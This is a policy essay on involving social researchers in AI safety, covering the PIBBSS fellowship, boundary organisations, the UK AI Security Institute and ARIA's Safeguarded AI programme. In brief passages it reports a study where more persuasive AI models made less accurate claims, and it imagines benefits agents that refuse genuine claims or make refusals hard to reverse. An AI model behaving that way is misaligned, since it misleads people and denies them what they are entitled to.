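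In 2024 the programme moved to London for three months, and PIBBSS hired a director to run it. PIBBSS cut the closing retreat for lack of money and later regretted doing so. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or better, and eight of nine said they would probably want to mentor again. The organisers saw more work on current AI systems and more results ready to publish.

None of the 12 projects listed for that year studied how AI affects people or institutions, unless one includes a journalist's preparation for writing about AI safety. The closest was a study of whether cooperation can evolve among language models, which applies an idea from the study of human culture to machines. This is a good use of social science for technical research, but it leaves out the welfare claimants.

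The drift away from social questions may have happened partly because mentors come from AI alignment and a fellow's project has to interest one of them, and partly because the organisers have come to favour more concrete technical research. In a funding appeal, PIBBSS still described its mission as engaging with both the natural and the social sciences, but said its current focus was building a scientific understanding of AI systems from the bottom up. It offered newcomers from theoretical fields help from experienced machine-learning engineers, but described no equivalent for technical researchers who need help from a lawyer or a sociologist.

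The newest call (PIBBSS, 2026) is broader, inviting political and economic theorists, linguists, media scholars and people from the humanities to apply for about 20 places in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. More than 73 people have completed the fellowship since 2022. The number of social researchers in the Cape Town group will show whether the longer list of fields makes a difference. The organisation, also called PrincInt, has looked to mathematics for longer positions. Early in 2026 it advertised two-year posts in Toronto, paying up to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, for research on the mathematics of interpreting AI models.

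All the figures on success come from the organisers or from surveys of people they had chosen. A fairer test would compare how many fellows and how many applicants who narrowly missed a place still work on AI risk two or three years later. This would be cheap, since the programme already has the applications, and it would show how much of the effect comes from the fellowship rather than from selecting people who were already heading into the field.

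PIBBSS also differs from embedding because a fellow works with one mentor and a group of other fellows, usually on a question the mentor cares about. Fisher's students sat inside a working group and asked about other people's decisions. The fellowship is a good way to recruit a political theorist to AI risk, but a team that wants its engineers to build something differently needs the theorist working alongside them.

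### Social researchers inside AI companies

Much less is public about the people who work inside AI companies. A conference paper from August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, describes AI safety as a trading zone between universities, companies, non-profits and governments. Its evidence includes safety experiments, job advertisements and a co-authorship map. The people who link universities and companies on that map could all be computer scientists, so the map doesn't show how many social researchers are involved.

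Individual careers show that social researchers can work inside technical groups. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 appeal for social scientists while at OpenAI, went on to lead work at Anthropic on the character of its Claude models. Her position differs from Viseu's because she helps to make the product. But her career doesn't show how many such jobs exist, and the forum estimate of at most two suitable openings a year for researchers who run human experiments is too old and too personal to settle the question.

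A company can also quickly remove translators and social researchers from its technical groups. Microsoft once had an ethics and society team that helped product groups turn the company's principles into designs. According to press reports, it had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut the team to about seven in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. It kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI. The eliminated team had worked more closely with the people building products, and it depended entirely on Microsoft for money.

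In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations. These could include social researchers, though the term "evaluator" doesn't require it. Testing whether a model can break into a computer system doesn't take a sociologist, but finding out why staff went ahead after a warning probably does, because the answer depends on deadlines, promotion rules and who felt able to object in a meeting.

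The terms of the arrangement will matter more than the job title. If the company pays the evaluators, it can end the work by not renewing a contract. If they see a model only in the week before release, they can delay the release but can hardly influence how engineers train the model. A sociologist among them would need access to the model, permission to interview staff and read internal discussions, and the right to publish her findings without the company's approval.

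## Setting up an organisation that answers to both sides

Embedded evaluators need an employer that the AI company doesn't control, and the welfare team has a similar problem. The benefits agency holds the appeal records and will use the answer, while universities employ the six researchers and judge their work. Either could take over the project without meaning to, the agency by asking for quick reports and the universities by rewarding only journal articles.

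One remedy is a boundary organisation, a body that stands between two groups, includes members of both and answers to both.

### Guston's three features

David Guston, who worked on science policy at Rutgers University, used the term for bodies between science and politics. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give such a body three features:

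- It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, for people to make and use boundary objects, such as a shared form or dataset.
- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It has a separate line of accountability to each side.

Accountability sets these bodies apart from an ordinary joint committee. Guston took the idea from principal-agent theory, which describes what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). Before the work starts, the agent knows more than the principal about its own abilities, and once the work is under way, the principal can't see everything the agent does. A minister who pays for research on AI agents, for example, can't easily judge whether the researchers are any good or whether they are working on her question. The usual remedies for these problems are incentives and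 monitoring.

A boundary organisation is an agent with two principals, politicians and scientists. Both can reward or punish it, so it has to satisfy both, and Guston argued that this makes it stable. If it drifts towards one side, the other objects. Many organisations protect themselves by keeping outside authorities at a distance, but a boundary organisation depends on opposing pressure from two of them.

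Guston presented this as a hypothesis. The workshop looked at five candidate organisations to see whether any fitted the description. It didn't set out to test whether such organisations move knowledge between science and policy better than others.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Guston's main illustration was the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. Six Democrats and six Republicans from the two houses sat on its board. Organisations that analyse policy often become attached to one party over time, but the Office earned a reputation for neutrality. Guston attributes that reputation to the Office's need to satisfy both parties, on its board and on the committees that requested its studies. Its staff negotiated partisan differences within each study and produced a report that either party could use. The reports usually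 set out several policy options and what each would involve, without recommending one.

In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office. Guston and colleagues describe the closure mainly as a sacrifice to budget cutting rather than a punishment for bias. If that is right, the Office did what it should have under the theory and still lost its funding, because one election gave one of its principals enough votes to end it. Its neutral reports may also have left it with few enemies and few defenders.

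The Office is also an awkward example because the two sides it answered to were political parties, not scientists and politicians. Scientists advised on its studies, but they couldn't dismiss its director or cut its budget. Guston and colleagues say only that its logic was similar to that of a boundary organisation.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

An organisation can have all three features and still produce work that nobody uses. Cash, Clark and colleagues argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that research influences decisions only if the people concerned see it as salient, credible and legitimate. They make the same argument in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

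- Salience is relevance to a choice that someone actually faces, at the time they face it.
- Credibility is whether the evidence and the people behind it meet standards of technical adequacy.
- Legitimacy is whether the process was fair and took account of the values and interests of those affected.

Audiences judge these qualities differently. A state geological survey's map of an underground water reserve may be credible to state officials because experts reviewed it, but not to a farmer who thinks the experts don't understand local conditions.

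Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose an audience scores a study out of 10 on each quality and ignores any study that scores below 4 on one of them. A study with 9 for credibility, 9 for legitimacy and 2 for salience would fail, while one with 5 for each would pass despite its lower total. Researchers who want to be taken seriously often respond to a failure by adding more rigour, which wouldn't help the first study because it lacks salience.

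Raising one quality can lower another. At the international maize and wheat centre CIMMYT, and in other conventional breeding programmes, scientists worried that they couldn't standardise their trials if farmers took part, so they kept the work in laboratories and greenhouses. This protected its credibility among scientists, but the new varieties weren't adapted to local conditions, didn't fit the way farmers worked, and lacked traits farmers wanted, such as good taste and storage life. Farmers also didn't regard the process as legitimate, because they had no part in it. CIMMYT later began testing several ways of involving them, but Cash and colleagues left the effects to future research.

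The Health Effects Institute, which was built to answer to two sides, shows the same trade-off. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency and car manufacturers distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. A vice president of an engine company and an official at the agency persuaded both sides to pay for an independent institute, at about $3 million a year each. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its board. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993 and found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. It recommended, among other things, that the institute work more closely with its sponsors and have staff who better understood the people it served.

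Relevance and believability don't always conflict. A forecasting centre set up in 1994 for Hawaii and other US-affiliated Pacific islands builds local managers' rainfall and river readings into its climate forecasts. The local data makes the forecasts more relevant to people who have to ration water, and more believable because they describe rivers those people know.

Poor legitimacy can also hide a technical mistake. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, official assessments used catch rates from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling and who disputed that the stock was healthy. They complained mainly that the process was unfair, but it had also left out their falling catches, which were a warning about the stock. Similarly, a claimants' group that calls the welfare study unfair may be pointing to missing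 data, such as phone calls the agency never logged.

### How much of this has evidence behind it

Cash and colleagues drew on a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and comparative case studies of water management, climate forecasting, plant breeding and fisheries. In one comparison, farmers and scientists in south-west Nebraska built a shared model of the underground water supply, with local managers and farm advisers acting as go-betweens. Several Texas districts without such go-betweens had no model good enough to persuade their constituents that limits on pumping were worthwhile. But districts differ in many ways, and go-betweens may be easier to keep where people already cooperate.

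*Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) acknowledges that most evidence for these ideas came from single case studies, mostly in a few rich countries. It examines a long-running research programme on farming at the edges of tropical forests, with sites in the Amazon, the Congo Basin and South-East Asia. Two of the seven researchers worked at the World Agroforestry Centre, and the programme gave the study institutional support, so the team had reasons to see the programme favourably.

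Their account is still useful here because one of the boundaries they describe was between disciplines. Natural scientists dominated the programme at first and tried to answer questions about social structure and incentives themselves. The results were mediocre and threatened the programme's credibility. Its leaders then gave natural and social scientists contracts to work in joint groups, sent them on field trips together, and had them agree on standards for collecting data. Partner institutions with a stronger commitment to social science sat on the steering group, which probably helped stop the natural scientists from setting the whole agenda. Clark and colleagues add that these governance arrangements were weaker than they might have been, especially in the early years.

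The joint work eventually produced models that estimated how many farmers would adopt a new technique, such as high-yield rice, and how much forest those farmers would clear as a result. An agronomist working alone could have estimated the yield but not the effect on the forest.

Clark and colleagues also distinguish three uses of research, which help a founder decide how elaborate an organisation to build. When researchers only want to understand something better, the work mainly needs to be credible. When one decision-maker has to choose, it must also be salient. When several parties with conflicting interests are bargaining, each will suspect the others of influencing the research, so it must be legitimate as well. The welfare team can publish a paper on agents' hidden grounds for refusal without a special organisation, but it may need one when the agency wants to automate refusals, claimants'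 groups want to stop it, and both sides quote the team's results.

### When there are more than two sides

John Parker and Beatrice Crona studied a university-based boundary organisation in *On being all things to all people* (2012). They had earlier mapped contacts between policymakers and researchers at Arizona State University's Decision Center for a Desert City, which the National Science Foundation has funded since 2004. A centre like this has to satisfy university administrators, academic departments, funders and public officials. Parker and Crona describe it as pulled between disciplinary and interdisciplinary work, basic and applied research, long-term studies and quick answers, and academic independence and work closer to consultancy. They concluded that such a centre doesn't reach a stable balance, and that its managers have to keep renegotiating because giving one audience what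 it wants changes what the others ask for.

This makes an objection to Guston's concept more serious. The idea of two principals assumes two identifiable sides that don't change. Clark Miller studied the scientific advisory body of the UN climate convention for the same workshop. He argued that the model is better suited to US domestic politics, where scientific and political institutions are long established, than to international affairs, where people are still arguing about who counts as a scientific authority.

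Cash and colleagues' own cases support Miller. Offshore and inshore fishermen wanted different things, so a body that answered to "the fishing industry" through the offshore fleet would have looked accountable while ignoring the inshore fishermen. The Health Effects Institute began with balanced funding from two sponsors, but the 1993 review recommended that it look beyond the car industry and insist less on that balance.

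Guston would reply that he never treated the boundary as fixed. He wrote that these organisations internalise the ambiguous and provisional character of the line between science and politics, and that people inside them keep negotiating where it runs. That addresses the criticism that the line is too sharp, but not the criticism that there are more than two parties.

AI risk research faces every part of this problem. A researcher may move from a university to a company to a government institute within five years. The same company can fund research, supply the models and be the subject of the findings. Social researchers may study that company's workers, customers or regulators, who want different things. A founder can start by listing everyone who could stop the work (by withdrawing money, data, staff or permission) and everyone the results could harm. For the welfare project, the first list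 contains the agency, the universities and the funder, and the second contains claimants and caseworkers. Anyone on only the second list needs a seat or a formal right to comment, because they have no other way to influence the organisation.

### Four AI bodies against the three features

These four bodies sit between different groups, and none was set up mainly to connect technical and social researchers. The table scores each on Guston's features, applied to the groups it sits between. The scores are judgements, and the accountability column matters most.

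| Body | Sides | Makes things both sides use | Includes both sides and mediators | Answers to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Researchers and governments | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government and AI researchers, including those in companies | Yes | Partly | No, formally only to ministers |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | AI safety and AI ethics | Little so far | Partly | Depends on its members' powers |
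| Future of Humanity Institute (closed) | Its outside funders and academic field, and its host faculty | Partly | Partly | No |

**The International AI Safety Report** reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026.

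The independent experts who write the International AI Safety Report have full discretion over its content. An advisory panel of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and gives a reluctant government a chance to weaken a sentence, but it also makes it harder for that government to disown the result. The AI report's process is faster and gives the scientists more independence, but governments remain free to withdraw their support. According to press reports, the United States did not back the 2026 edition, though it had backed the first.

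The report lists its contributors and their institutions but not their disciplines, so it doesn't show what share are social scientists. Calculating that would require looking up each writer's training and deciding how to classify people with two backgrounds. Social researchers did contribute, and the first edition's senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. But advisers comment on drafts and the writers decide what goes in them, so a count should keep the two roles separate.

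The topics also changed. The first edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, though it still covers social topics such as labour markets and human autonomy. A narrower report may be more salient to governments worried about cyberattacks and less salient to a welfare agency.

The UK AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and societal impacts were among the things it planned to test. In February 2025 the government renamed it and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

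The change removed some topics from the institute's social research but did not end it. Institute staff went on to work with university researchers on a study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants in the UK. They found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The institute's agenda for cognitive scientists and its grants to outside researchers also date from after the change. But a sociologist there could more easily study whether criminals use AI agents to file false benefit claims than whether an agent refuses genuine claims from one ethnic group more often, even though both studies need the same skills.

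The institute does well at making things that several sides can use, such as Inspect, its open-source software for testing models, which is available to companies, universities and other governments. Its accountability is weak because it is part of a government department. Ministers could change its subject matter with an announcement, and nobody outside government, including social researchers, had a vote. Companies have some informal power over it because they give it access to their models voluntarily. Being part of government also gives it advantages that a university centre would struggle to match, including security clearance and a direct route to ministers.

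The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI comes closest to bridging the gap between the AI safety and AI ethics communities that the publication studies measured. It is a non-profit whose president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it held conferences in Paris in February 2025 and February 2026. It commits itself to both fields in its name, and safety and ethics researchers can speak on the same programme at its conferences.

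A conference brings people together without requiring them to produce anything jointly. The association's first meeting led to a public call to action, which people can sign without changing how they work. A standard way of reporting who a failure harmed would better satisfy Guston's first feature. The association's accountability depends on its rules. If members elect the board and each community has reserved seats, its leaders have to keep both communities satisfied. If the board chooses its own successors, members who disagree can only leave. A conference where nine out of ten accepted papers came from one community would soon lose the other.

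**The Future of Humanity Institute** at Oxford studied large-scale risks to humanity, including those from AI, for nearly 19 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005. Its staff included philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists. It depended on outside grants, but the Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of, controlled its hiring.

According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote in the final report that its fast, flexible style didn't fit the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took reading and writing 308 emails, even after both the funder and the university had approved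 it.

These accounts come from the institute's side, the university's public comments were brief, and other explanations are possible. A controversy in early 2023 over an old racist email by Bostrom, for which he apologised, may have affected the decision to let the contracts lapse, though it can't have caused the freeze, which began in 2020. The faculty may also have had ordinary reasons for caution, since it would be responsible for staff whose grants ran out.

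The Future of Humanity Institute answered to its funders for results and to Oxford's philosophy faculty for procedure, but the funders and the faculty never had to agree with each other. The funders had no formal position from which to negotiate with the faculty, and the faculty gained little from the institute's success in fields other than philosophy. One of the institute's groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI, became an independent non-profit in 2021 and continued after the institute closed.

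### What a founder has to decide

Suppose the welfare project works well enough that the six researchers want to turn it into a permanent centre that tests AI agents for several agencies. They would have to settle four matters before hiring anyone.

A university host offers credibility, students and colleagues, but it may control every contract. A government department offers data and influence, but a minister can change the centre's remit. An independent charity controls its own affairs, but has to negotiate for access and raise all its money. For the welfare centre, a university is probably the best host to start with, because claimants' groups are unlikely to trust a test the agency runs on itself.

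The founders should ask who signs off a grant and how long the last three approvals took. They should also agree on the terms of separation while relations are good. The host might promise 12 months' notice and let the centre take its name, data and unspent grants elsewhere. The Future of Humanity Institute's host could stop it from hiring, and the institute's difficulties lasted about four years.

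The welfare centre's board could have seven members: two technical researchers, two social researchers, one person from the agencies, one from a claimants' organisation, and an independent chair. A decision needs four votes, so each pair of researchers has to persuade at least two other members. A board of six, with three from each side, could deadlock on every hard question, though it would look fairer. The set of seats shouldn't be permanent, either. If claimants' advocates and caseworkers turn out to want different things, the board needs a way to add a seat without starting again.

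The Health Effects Institute let its sponsors, which included car companies, tell it what they needed to know but not choose who did the research. The sponsors approved the board's members, and after that the board was independent. The board appointed the committees that planned and reviewed the research, and it gave final approval to the investigators those committees recommended.

One person can also answer to two sides. The county farm advisers in the Nebraska case were hired by a locally elected board and also answered to a university department. The welfare centre could appoint its senior sociologist in a similar way. The centre's board would judge whether her work is useful, and a sociology department would judge whether it is good sociology. Her two annual reviews may contradict each other, so the centre and the department should write down in advance how much each one counts.

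Each party that can veto a publication adds to the risk that a finding never appears. If the agency, the university and the funder each independently blocked one paper in ten, only about 73% of the centre's papers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would clear all three.

The blocked papers also wouldn't be a random selection. Suppose the centre writes 20 papers, eight of which show that an agency's AI agents make refusals harder to reverse, and the agency blocks three of those eight. Readers would see five unfavourable papers out of 17, or 29%, instead of eight out of 20, or 40%, so the published work would be misleading overall even if every paper was accurate.

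A right to comment gives the agency most of what it can reasonably ask for. The agency could have 30 days to correct factual errors and point out details that would identify a claimant, and could then publish its response next to the paper. The Health Effects Institute did something similar with scientific criticism, printing its review committee's critique alongside each investigator's report.

Some details need to stay secret, such as the exact wording that makes a benefits agent approve a false claim. The centre could let the agency ask for such a passage to be removed, and a security expert accepted by both sides could decide within two weeks. If the passage is removed, the centre could print a note in its place explaining why. The agency could then protect its system from fraud without hiding how often the system refuses people who qualify.

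## Funding the work for long enough

A good board and a fair publication rule won't help the welfare project if its money runs out while the lawyer and the engineer are still learning to understand each other. A team's funding horizon, the time for which it can count on its money, also affects what people are willing to start. Few sociologists would spend a year learning how engineers test AI agents if their contract ended six months later.

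### Why mixed teams look weak at first

The best evidence on slow starts comes from the National Cancer Institute's tobacco research centres. Hall, Moser and colleagues (2012) compared up to ten years of the centres' publications with those from ordinary NIH grants to individual investigators in the same field. All the grants began between 1994 and 2004. The centres published less at first but more over the whole period. Their papers had more co-authors on average and appeared in journals with similar impact factors, so the centres didn't publish more by aiming at weaker journals.

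A funder who judged the centres during the lag would have concluded that individual grants were the better buy. The lag also lasts longer than yearly figures suggest, because a team's total takes longer to catch up than its annual output. In this invented example, a mixed team and a set of individual grants cost the same:

| Year | Mixed team, papers that year | Mixed team, total | Individual grants, papers that year | Individual grants, total |
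|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 9 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 39 | 6 | 36 |

The mixed team publishes more papers per year than the other team from year three, but its total doesn't catch up until year five. If the grant lasts three years, the final report will list 12 papers to the other team's 18, even though the mixed team is by then publishing faster.

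As in any matched comparison, stronger staff could explain the recovery. The National Cancer Institute's own team science group also ran the study, according to the institute's *Studying Team Science* page. The centres had enough money to outlast the lag, so the comparison can't show how many mixed teams on short grants would have recovered with more time.

### What long, forgiving grants do for individuals

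*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) compares two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, appoints scientists for five years and typically renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and the second is much more sensitive to performance. Scientists the institute drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The institute funds people instead of projects, so scientists can abandon a bad idea without asking anyone. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

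Azoulay and colleagues open with the story of Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it, had strong evidence within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique. He wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if the project had failed. Scientists whose risky projects failed have less reason to tell their stories, so the study needed a comparison group.

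Azoulay and colleagues compared Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those who most resembled the investigators. They estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also raised the number of flops, defined as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, by 35%. The Hughes investigators also moved to newer topics. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks, since if Hughes had simply picked better scientists, they should have had fewer flops.

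Manso had earlier modeled mathematically why this might happen. Suppose a team can choose a safe study, which has a 90% chance of producing a result before any review, or a risky one, which has a 25% chance of a result within 18 months and a 60% chance within four years. The risky result is worth three times as much. At an 18-month review, the safe study has an expected value of 0.9 and the risky one 0.75 (0.25 × 3). At four years, the figures are 0.9 and 1.8. The 18-month review therefore favors the safe study even for a team that cares only about the value of its work. A team that also cares about its jobs has another reason to avoid the risky study, which has a 75% chance of producing nothing by the first review.

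According to the model, a funder who wants risky work should promise in advance not to stop it after poor early results, even if stopping would look sensible at the time. Researchers who expect the funder to stop will choose a safe study from the start. Quick feedback also helps in the model, because it keeps people from wasting years on an approach that isn't working.

This evidence applies only indirectly to mixed teams. A Hughes investigator leads a laboratory of 10 to 25 students, postdocs and technicians, who don't have to learn one another's disciplines before they can begin. The institute also picks people who are already outstanding and gives them a long horizon, freedom, good feedback and prestige all at once, so the study can't show how much the length of the grant contributes. Funding people instead of projects is also harder with a team, because the funder must decide what happens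 to the rest of the team when one member leaves.

### Applying for money repeatedly

Short grants also mean more applications, and applications from mixed teams seem to fail more often. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analyzed 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. They scored each proposal by its mix of fields and the distance between them, much as Leahey and colleagues scored articles, and found that proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded. According to a summary by Nature Asia, this held regardless of the year, the number of fields or the main field.

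The result is correlational, and the more interdisciplinary proposals may simply have been worse. A proposal that combines distant fields is hard to write, and its applicants may have less of a track record together. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that reviewers may be part of the problem, because specialists in one discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a team plans to combine several. Funders aren't avoiding teams in general. The National Research Council committee found that the US National Science Foundation made more awards with several lead investigators in 2012 than in 2003, while the number with a single lead held steady. These awards weren't necessarily interdisciplinary, though, since several leads can share a discipline.

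Short grants make this worse, as some invented success rates show. If 20% of single-discipline proposals and 15% of mixed ones succeed, a single-discipline team needs five applications for each award and a mixed team needs about seven. A four-year project on 18-month grants needs three awards, so the mixed team would write about 20 applications. At one person-month each, these would take 7% of the welfare project's 288 person-months, compared with a little over 2% for a single four-year grant.

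### ARIA's offer to social researchers

The AI safety programme Safeguarded AI is an example of what can happen when social researchers get a short grant alongside long-running technical work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder for ambitious technology, put £59 million into the programme. Its original goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that must prove mathematically that another system's action is safe enough before allowing it. For example, a gatekeeper for a power grid might approve a plan only after proving that the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit.

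People have to choose that limit, and the choice isn't technical. In October 2024 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call invited economists, lawyers, political scientists and other social researchers to work on such questions. It offered £3.4 million, or 5.8% of the programme's money, for two to six teams over up to 18 months. One suggested topic was societal risk curves, which engineers use in aviation and nuclear power to plot how often accidents kill more than a given number of people. A society might tolerate one accident a year that kills one person but want fewer than one every 10,000 years that kills a thousand. ARIA wanted ways to find out where people would draw such a curve for AI. Other topics included how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about risk, and how to share the economic benefits.

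The agency avoided some of the problems that Bammer describes. Applicants wrote at most four pages and could expect an answer within six weeks of the deadline. A programme director chose the portfolio after hearing from expert reviewers, so a proposal with obvious strengths and weaknesses could still be funded. One criterion was whether a proposal brought together people from different disciplines.

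ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the winners names six projects and their leaders:

- AI systems that follow the law (Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI)
- better formal models of society (Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute)
- governance of organisations that develop advanced AI (Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations)
- ways to verify that an AI system is safe without revealing private information (Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security)
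- ways to combine people's preferences about safety (Markus Brill, University of Warwick)
- public deliberation about what AI systems should be required to do (Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation)

The average award was at most about £567,000. At £8,000 a person-month, that pays for about 71 person-months, or roughly four people for 18 months. The welfare project's contestability test alone needs 84 person-months.

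The social teams' grants were also shorter than those for the technical teams in the same part of the programme. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for 27 to 30 months to teams building the software infrastructure and the interfaces, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The technical work was due to run until the end of 2027, but the social teams' funding would end around autumn 2026. The social teams were supposed to influence the design early and then leave. A second phase, worth £1 million, would pay researchers to evaluate the effects on society once the technology had taken shape.

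This plan treats most of the social work as a sequential task, in which the social teams hand over their results and the technical teams build on them. The call did allow social teams to work with technical ones "depending on the nature of the project", and the agency met every team each quarter and held optional events. But if choosing a risk limit is a reciprocal task, like defining a contestable decision, the social teams need to still be on the project when the first proof turns out to be about something the public doesn't care about.

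### When the technical plan changed

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit to develop the machine-learning systems for its Safeguarded AI programme. It paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, due on 1 October 2025, and the winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published that November, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why the agency had cancelled the competition. He said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities he had wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought the selection would probably end with no winner. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call.

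According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann's revised plan for the programme, the agency moved the £18 million into mathematical tools that AI agents can use to prove that software is correct. Ammann, who earlier founded the organisation behind the PIBBSS fellowship, had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency also dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy and transport and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, contracts for the teams working on tools, which include the six social teams, did not change.

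So the social teams kept their money but lost some of the intended users of their work. The 2024 call listed four kinds of output that would count as success, and the machine-learning strand was a named user of two. Mathematical theories could become the specifications that its safety-checking systems trained on, and decision-making procedures could go into the bylaws of the organisation that won the £18 million. A team that wrote such bylaws would now have to find another organisation to adopt them. The agency had said it would judge projects by how well they could shape the design and deployment of the technology, so a team could do everything it had promised and still score badly because its funder changed course.

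The shift to cybersecurity probably also made the remaining work harder to connect with the public, because far more people have a view on how many power cuts are acceptable than on what properties a firewall should provably have.

### What the six teams have produced

The clearest result so far is *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a paper posted in September 2026, about 18 months after the grants were due to start. It applies social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, to the problem of collective consent. Its acknowledgements name the grant that Brill's team won.

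Other work overlaps with the projects but does not name its funders. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, propose aligning AI and institutions together. About 30 people wrote the paper, including Edelman and Lowe, who lead one of the six teams, and Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of how rarely AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse illegal orders even when refusing goes against the interests of the person they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an outside analysis, traces the idea to the law of agency, under which a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants. In the welfare project, an agent built this way would refuse to send a letter that breached the duty to give reasons, even if the benefits agency told it to. These papers show that the team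 leaders were productive, but they do not show what the 18-month grants added.

The agency's pages describe the six projects but don't list their results, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the grants shaped the technical work. The teams could answer this with little effort by each publishing a short note on which technical teams used which of their results.

The second phase hadn't opened when ARIA last updated its main *Safeguarded AI* page, which lists the sociotechnical call as archived and only a cybersecurity call as open. ARIA had planned to open the second phase around late 2026, so it hadn't missed its date. But Ammann didn't mention the phase in the May 2026 plan, and described the part of the programme it belongs to as fully funded. The £1 million may be part of that budget, or it may have gone elsewhere. If nothing replaces it and ARIA doesn't extend the first grants, the programme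 could spend its last year building tools with no money set aside for studying how they affect people.

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers new funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified cybersecurity software, so one of those teams could get as much as all six social teams shared.

### Why the share of the budget is a poor guide

People who argue for social research inside technical programmes often point to the Human Genome Project, the public effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its US funders, the NIH and the Department of Energy, put 3% to 5% of their annual genome budgets into research on ethical, legal and social questions. ARIA's share, 5.8%, is slightly higher, and the extra £1 million would raise it to 7.5%.

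The agency did well by that measure. But the genome programme provided funding every year for more than a decade, and the NIH continued it afterwards, so a law professor supervising doctoral students on genetic privacy could expect money for later students. The programme also shows that steady funding isn't enough. Critics complained that much of its research had little influence on policy or laboratory work, which fits a programme that ran mostly separately from the science.

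Other funders have also made long grants. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in Cambridge in 2016 with philosophers, computer scientists and historians among its members. In 2023 the university made it part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This gave the Leverhulme Centre a place in the university's structure before its ten-year grant ended, a much better position than the Future of Humanity Institute had at Oxford. Its researchers probably still have to raise money for particular projects.

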